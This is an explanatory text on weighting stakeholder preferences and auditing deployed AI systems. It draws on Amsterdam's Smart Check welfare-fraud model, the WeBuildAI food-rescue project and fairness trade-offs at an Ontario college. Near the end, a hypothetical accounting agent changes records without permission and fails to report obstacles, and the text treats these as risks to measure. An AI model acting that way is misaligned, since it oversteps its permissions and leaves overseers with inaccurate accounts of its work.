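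*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high, but in those cases they chose accuracy when more interpretability meant less of it. A deployer that asked people only how important interpretability is would have wrongly concluded that they wanted it prioritized over accuracy in high-stakes applications.

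*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites surveys of dermatology patients in which explainability accounted for more of the total importance (26.6%) than accuracy (20.6%). Like weights, these percentages depend on the range of values respondents saw for each property, so they don't necessarily contradict the juries.

The largest body of evidence on preferences for medical AI comes from choice experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 of them in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of 30 applications. Clinicians also cared about response time and how they would interact with the system, while patients and the public cared more about cost. But only one study included both professionals and the public, so most of these differences come from comparing studies of different products.

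Privacy came last in eight of the 30 applications. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, for example, Australians eligible for screening chose between programmes that differed in six ways, including accuracy, privacy and waiting time. Zhang and colleagues list accuracy as the most important and privacy as the least. Yet in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, most people put privacy before performance, even in a medical scenario, most likely because they had to choose which value should take priority without being told how much of each was at stake.

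People can also care most about something the deployer left out. In Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* found that the most important feature, with 31.5% of the total, was who bears responsibility for treatment decisions. The invented hospital has no such criterion, but it could meet this concern through its procedures by making a named doctor responsible for every decision.

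People who agree that a property matters may still disagree about its definition. Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, asked 51 people about statements that matched six definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes such as sex, and also supported equal error rates between groups. They disagreed about whether each group should have the same share of successful applicants when the groups differ in how many are qualified. The two popular requirements can conflict, because leaving out an attribute doesn't make error rates equal, and correcting unequal rates may require using that attribute. An expert therefore has to explain this conflict before anyone votes.

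Small qualitative studies can help find the reasons behind such answers. In *What's really important?*, Schaff, Fischer-Hübner and colleagues explored how 11 clinicians in Sweden saw the priorities among requirements for trustworthy AI. A study this small can reveal a concern that a questionnaire missed, but not how common it is.

### Combining the groups' views

Suppose doctors, patients and nurses in the invented hospital example each agree on their own group's set of weights. The last three columns give each tool's total under each group's weights.

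| Invented hospital example | Reliability | Fairness | Privacy | Explainability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 70 | 62 | 28 |
| Patients | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 70 | 67 | 26 |
| Nurses | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 20 | 52 | 78 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 53 | 60 | 44 |

Averaging the weights selects B, which no group ranks first. B may still be a good decision. By each group's own weights, it scores 8 points below the doctors' favourite, 3 below the patients' and 26 below the nurses', whereas A scores 58 below the nurses' favourite. But the hospital should call B a compromise and not claim that people wanted it.

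Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the doctors claimed that only reliability mattered, A's average would rise to 63 and B's would stay at about 60, so the doctors would get their favourite.

Voting uses less information. If each group votes for its favourite, A wins by two votes to one. With three options, the Borda rule, which amounts to averaging rankings, gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and none for last. A gets 4 points, B 3 and C 2, so A wins again. Neither method takes into account that the patients barely prefer A to B while the nurses strongly object to A.

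In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that is often cited against all such procedures. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
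- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If three equal groups rank the options X, Y, Z, then Y, Z, X, and then Z, X, Y, two groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The Borda rule breaks the condition about pairs, because removing a third option can change how the other two compare. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *b* wins with 3 points to 2 for *a*. If *c* dropped out, *a* and *b* would tie, although neither voter had changed their mind about them.

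Arrow's theorem implies that every voting rule has some defect, so the hospital should choose its rule before anyone knows which tool it would favour. The theorem doesn't show that group decisions are impossible or that every result is arbitrary. A circle can't occur among the hospital's three tools, because no set of weights puts B last. On every criterion, B scores at least as high as a mixture of 60% of A's score and 40% of C's, so its total can never be below both of theirs. The theorem also doesn't cover averaged weights, which express how much people care as well as their order of preference. But averaging assumes that a point means the same to a nurse as to a doctor, and nobody can verify that.

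Deliberation can change people's views. OPTN's staff planned to ask committee members to explain the benefits of the opposing view and the weaknesses of their own. They wanted agreement, but not unanimity, on which sets of weights to simulate. The outcome of deliberation also depends partly on chance. The two British juries followed the same programme, yet on the question of recruitment the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

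A veto protects people whom the others could outvote. If the hospital let representatives of the worse-served patient group reject any tool with too wide a gap, they might block A, and B would then beat C by two groups to one. A veto works like a floor, except that people apply it after seeing the options. It can block every tool and leave patients with current practice, which may be worse for the same group. The hospital could therefore limit the veto to serious harms and ask for written reasons.

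### A system built from participants' weights

Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, often by convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share donations more equally without making volunteers drive much further.

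The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the recipient organisations. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. A program estimated weights for these factors from each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and then pick whichever model represented them better. For every new donation, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.

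The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Staff got the largest share because they knew the whole operation. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member's vote counted about five times as much as that of each person from a recipient organisation.

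*WeBuildAI* reports a test on 1,760 past donations. The median recipient organisation got four donations instead of two, and donations went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are good results, but in 2019 the researchers still planned to try the system in daily use. The lung score is therefore better evidence that an organisation can run a system on weights that the people involved helped to set.

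The system showed a staff member its twelve highest-ranked recipients, but the list often omitted every group's first choice, as averaging does in the hospital example. Seven participants asked to see those first choices too. A deployer could show each group's first choice next to the combined result.

### Objections to participation

Critics point out that panels often don't represent the people affected. The food project left out the people who ate the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. All but one of its participants were white. In the lung exercise, 44% of participants worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were counted as patients, a category that included families and donors. Only about ten of these 57 people were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was, although this group had the most to lose from a low weight on urgency. Many came from the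 Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to join.

Random selection represents small groups less reliably than it seems to. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have no member on about 40% of randomly chosen juries of 18. The organisers can reserve extra seats for people at particular risk. They can also argue that the realistic alternative is usually a few managers, who represent patients even less well than a jury does.

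Another objection is that consultation can make people seem influential without giving them any power. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may exhaust participants. Taking part in the food project made people trust the charity more, and a cynical organisation could seek that trust while ignoring what people say. The best protection is to state beforehand which decisions the panel will make and to publish the panel's weights alongside the final ones. Openness can also reduce trust, as it did for one volunteer in Pittsburgh who saw how little weight the charity's staff gave to poverty and access to food.

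Participants may also reject the whole project, as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients did when it opposed the city's screening model. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can itself be a form of participation. A panel that may only divide weights among AI products cannot reject all of them, so its options should include using no AI. This matters more if the panel consists of specialists, who may view AI more favorably. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 79.7% of self-described AI experts viewed health facilities that use AI positively, compared with 46.2% of patients who knew nothing about AI.

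Participation is also expensive. Jurors in the British juries received £500 each, or £18,000 in total, before the cost of facilitators and witnesses. That is a small part of a £10 million contract but could exceed the price of a clinic's software. A deployer can save money by calculating the tipping points first. If the weights turn out not to affect the choice, the deployer may need a jury only to look for missing criteria.

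### Dividing the authority

For an AI system that could seriously harm people outside the organisation, these arguments support dividing the decision by type of question. The law sets the initial minimum standards. Experts measure the options and explain what the differences would mean for patients, and staff test whether the tools work on a normal shift. A panel with a large share of affected people then sets the weights and can propose further minimum standards to protect against harms those people would bear.

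Managers should still make the final decision, because they answer for it and a regulator won't accept "a panel chose the weights" as an excuse. They should be free to reject the panel's ranking only if they publish their reasons. This arrangement gives the panel influence without making it responsible for a budget it doesn't control. Jakesch and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which practitioners would have to justify choices that go against commonly held preferences.

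When a tool drafts internal memos, the staff who use it bear most of the consequences, so they and their managers can set the weights together. If the organisation began using the same tool for letters refusing benefits, it would need to include outside participants in setting the weights.

A small clinic can start with weights from published studies of similar uses and check which of them, if changed, would alter its choice. In the three-group example, the choice depends only on how much explainability should count relative to reliability. The clinic could ask a dozen patients and nurses that question in an evening, after a clinician explains the consequences of a missed case and of a wrong alert. Someone outside the department that wants the product should choose the participants and write the question.

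## Checking the ranking after deployment

A deployer ranks its options using past cases, trials or vendors' figures. Once a system is in use, the people it assesses may differ from those in the tests, staff may react to it in unexpected ways, and the vendor may change the model. The ranking can then be wrong even if everyone still agrees on how much each property matters. Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications is an unusually well-documented case, because the city tested its model for bias, changed it, tried it on real applicants and let outsiders check the results.

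### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When a welfare application looks suspicious, Amsterdam's caseworkers pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted the model to send fewer people to investigators, find errors in a larger share of those it sent, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

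The city built the model itself, using an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up separate contributions from the facts about an applicant, so staff can see what raised the score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

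Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that analysed the model, found weaknesses in its training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been more likely to apply it to migrants, the model could have learned to do the same.

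### Four definitions of fairness

The table shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four definitions of fairness. Under each definition, the model is fair if the two percentages are equal.

| Definition | What it measures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
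| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants not needing investigation whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the definitions show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate shows the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations can be distressing, and officials wanted them to burden each group equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

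On the city's measure, the first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few deployers do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

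### Why the definitions conflict

The base rate is the share of a group that really does need investigating. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. For each group,

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose the city had managed to equalize the share of each group wrongly flagged at exactly 14%. Only 53% of the Dutch applicants did not need investigating, so the model would have wrongly flagged 14/53 of them, or about 26%. Among the non-Dutch applicants, 40% did not need investigating, so it would have wrongly flagged 14/40 of them, or 35%. An applicant who did not need investigating would therefore still have been more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. When base rates differ, the two measures can both be equal across groups only if the model never flags anyone wrongly.

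In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova describes a related conflict in tools that predict reoffending. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the false discovery rate and *t* the share of people needing investigation whom the model catches, then

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × *t*

Suppose the model flags half of the applicants who need investigating in both groups, and a third of its flags are wrong in each. With the base rates above, the false positive rate is about 22% for Dutch applicants and 38% for non-Dutch applicants. To make these rates equal, the city would have to accept a difference between the groups in one of the other two measures.

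Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Of the people who receive a score of 30%, about 30% in each group turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Positive cases have the same average score in each group.
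- Negative cases have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every case perfectly. They can come close to holding only if one of those conditions is close to being met. The same is true when people assign the scores, so Amsterdam could not have avoided the conflict by keeping its caseworkers.

The theorems do not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, and a perfect one would have no gaps in its error rates. The measured base rates also depend on who decided which applicants needed investigating. If investigators judged migrants more harshly, the true base rates could be closer together than the measured ones, and the conflict smaller than it appears.

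### The reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to correct the bias by changing the weight of each training case. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between migrant background and suspicion in the training data.

After retraining, the model's false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

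The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, but sources give different dates for the trial. The Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness* gives April to July and lists September as the algorithm's end date. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register entry describes the evaluation as still to come, so July was probably a planned end date. August seems more likely to be when the trial ended, but the start date remains uncertain.

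The accounts differ more seriously on the results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch. According to the city's project summary, the model appeared to do better than the old method in an evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

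Lighthouse Reports explains its methods in much more detail, so its account is easier to check. However, its figures came from tests that the city ran for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left no direct comparison between the two.

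Both accounts of the bias could be right, because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, which could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 20%, the numbers would be about 176 and 144, which is about as large a difference as chance would explain. The reversal justified concern, but it was weak evidence of how the model would have treated women over several years.

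### Objections and the decision to stop

The city had presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

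Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that the reweighted model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, even if it treated migrants fairly on average. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment.

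Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the pilot to autumn 2024, which conflicts with the other accounts, including the newsroom's own longer analysis. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

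How much the decision shows about the city's priorities depends on which account of the pilot is correct. If the model was better than caseworkers at finding errors, officials gave up that benefit because they could not rule out discrimination, which means they treated fairness as a minimum requirement. If it was no better, they gave up very little, and almost any weighting of the properties would have led to the same decision. The choice of the false positive share is clearer evidence of the city's priorities, because the city explained why it preferred equal burdens to equally reliable flags.

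The pilot mostly exposed problems with the measurements and does not show that equal burdens were the wrong aim. The model had learned from data in which most people needed investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias had no such obvious remedy, and the team wanted about 12 more months to study it.

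The city also applied its fairness floor only to the software. It returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping Smart Check also meant choosing a biased process. Henk Kroon, an opponent of the system who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials could hide behind it and that its mistakes would be harder to correct. These are fair reasons to require more of software, but they don't excuse leaving the caseworkers' bias unaddressed. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

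### Buying first and correcting later

Amsterdam built its model and so could retrain it, but a deployer that buys a finished system can usually adjust only the outputs. *Fairness Theatre* tests how much such adjustments achieve at a public college in Ontario, which uses purchased software to predict which new students will not complete their programmes. Advisers contact the students the software flags.

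The researchers could not experiment on the college's operational model, so they built a similar one using 168,550 student records. They treated this model as a product they could not alter and applied six published correction methods to it. They tested each method separately for age, gender and residency on 42,138 records they had set aside. In the table, a "missed" student is one who did not succeed although the model predicted success.

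| Results by residency | Domestic students expected to succeed | International students expected to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Relabel borderline cases | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Replace predictions judged biased | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Force similar rates of expected success | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

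The second and third rows show corrections that widened the gap they were supposed to narrow. Both implementations treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. The "favourable" correction also harmed some of them, because advisers don't call a struggling student whom the model predicts will succeed.

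When the researchers set the relabelling method to favour the group with the lower expected success rate, the gap fell from about 16 points to 8.6. But the share of struggling domestic students whom the model missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. With the same setting, the method that replaces biased predictions changed nothing.

The last row looks much better, but acting on its flags would take more work. The method flagged more than half of all students, while the uncorrected model flagged between 8% and 25%, depending on the group. At the method's rate, each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

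Another method almost eliminated the difference between men and women in how often the model recognised students who would succeed. It did so by making the model predict success for nearly everyone, and the share of struggling women the model missed rose from 56% to 84%. The title refers to this kind of result, where a dashboard shows a smaller gap but students are no better off, or worse off. Two of the six methods changed few predictions or none, so they left the original differences largely in place.

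The study covers one college and a replica of its model, so the exact figures may not apply to a real product. The researchers also had to adapt several methods to work without access to the model, and better adaptations might improve the results. But a buyer would also lack that access, and adjusting the model's outputs cannot add information about students that the model never used.

A deployer that plans to buy a product and correct it later should rank each product on its results as delivered. It can include a corrected version as a separate option, but only after testing the correction on its own cases and counting the extra work for staff. If the correction matters to the choice, the contract should let the deployer see who was in the training data, have the model retrained when circumstances change, and claim a remedy if differences between groups exceed an agreed limit. Even with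 access to the model, a deployer may not be able to correct it, as Amsterdam's pilot showed.

### A checking procedure

The two cases suggest a procedure that a deployer can plan before it signs a contract:

1. Run a trial in which the system assesses real cases while the existing process still makes the decisions. Record the results of both.
2. Measure every criterion for each affected group, including groups that the correction did not target. Check a random sample of people the system did not flag, because nobody will otherwise discover whom it missed.
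3. Set limits in advance, with some that trigger a review and others that suspend the system. Name the person who must act.
4. Keep a dated record of the model version, definitions, results, weights and reasons.
5. Give an outsider enough access to repeat the main tests.

Deployers can derive many of the limits from the ranking. In the invented hospital example, B beat A by 20 points under the panel's weights, so the hospital can calculate how far each of B's results could fall before B lost that lead. The table assumes the other results stay the same.

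| Invented hospital example | When the hospital chose B | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 86% | Below 82% | Review, because B no longer beats A |
| Gap between patient groups | 3 points | Above 6 points | Review, because B's lead over A has almost gone |
| Correct alerts that clinicians dismiss | Not measured | 7% or more | Review, because B no longer leads to more treated cases than C |
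| Faults that pass without a warning | 0.8% | Above 1% | Suspend, because B misses the safety floor |

Some of these limits take a long time to test. The hospital would need about 300 sepsis cases to show that a fall from 86% to 82% was unlikely to be due to chance. It can start a review on weaker evidence, because a review takes little effort and a delay could harm patients. For silent faults, it can repeat the deliberate tests instead of waiting for real faults to accumulate.

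Deployers should also set a limit that a trial can show has been met. Amsterdam's official stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, but no trial can provide certainty. The city could have set a maximum difference in false positive shares, such as 2 percentage points, and worked out how many applications it needed to test for it. If the model wrongly flagged about 10% of people, it would take roughly 3,600 applications to distinguish a gap of that size from chance, more than twice the number in the pilot. Another 12 months would probably have been enough, although more applicants would have faced needless investigations.

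The written record also matters after a system closes. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use. Yet it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, and it gives no pilot results. The entry could easily mislead a city considering a similar model. If officials had added each result with its date, outsiders could also tell more easily when the pilot took place.

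Outsiders can audit a system even when privacy law bars them from seeing individual records. Amsterdam could not give Lighthouse Reports individual applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. The totals showed the bias against parents that the city had missed. A dishonest deployer could return false totals, but giving a regulator or contracted auditor the right to watch the tests run would reduce that risk.

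Such audits are still uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few independent evaluations cover public systems in actual use. It examines a public employment agency's working system using five years of decisions, and follows applicants through the whole recruitment process instead of testing the model alone. Amsterdam would have needed a similar approach to learn whether investigators treated flagged applicants equally, since a fair first screening can still lead to unfair refusals.

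### When the model changes

A model update creates a new option, even if the product keeps its name and price. It can make the product better in one way and worse in another. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to prepare accounts and tests a new version of the model behind it. In every 1,000 tasks, the old model takes 4 improper actions, such as changing records without permission, and fails 5 times to report an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. The new model takes 2 improper actions but fails to report 9 obstacles.

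The new model is better only if the firm considers an improper action more than twice as harmful as an unreported obstacle. A firm whose staff check every file might be more willing to accept the update than one that sends the accounts straight to clients.

The deployer's set-up also affects the result. The software through which a firm uses the model might include instructions to list any missing files, which could reduce the omissions. Other software may lack those instructions, so a firm has to test the version and settings it will use. Where the contract allows, the firm should keep the old version until the new one has passed.

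Updates to rival products can also change the ranking. In the invented hospital example, B has 70 points and C has 44. If an update let C catch 86% of cases instead of 80%, with its other results unchanged, C would overtake B with 74 points. The hospital would not have to switch for a 4-point lead, since retraining staff and moving data cost money. But it would have to revise the safety case for B, which relies on B catching more cases than C.

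After an update, the deployer should check the floors first, then measure the criteria again and recalculate the totals. It can keep the old weights if the new results fall within the ranges people saw when they set those weights. If an updated tool caught 97% of sepsis cases, the hospital would have to ask its panel for new weights, because the panel judged only the move from 80% to 90%.
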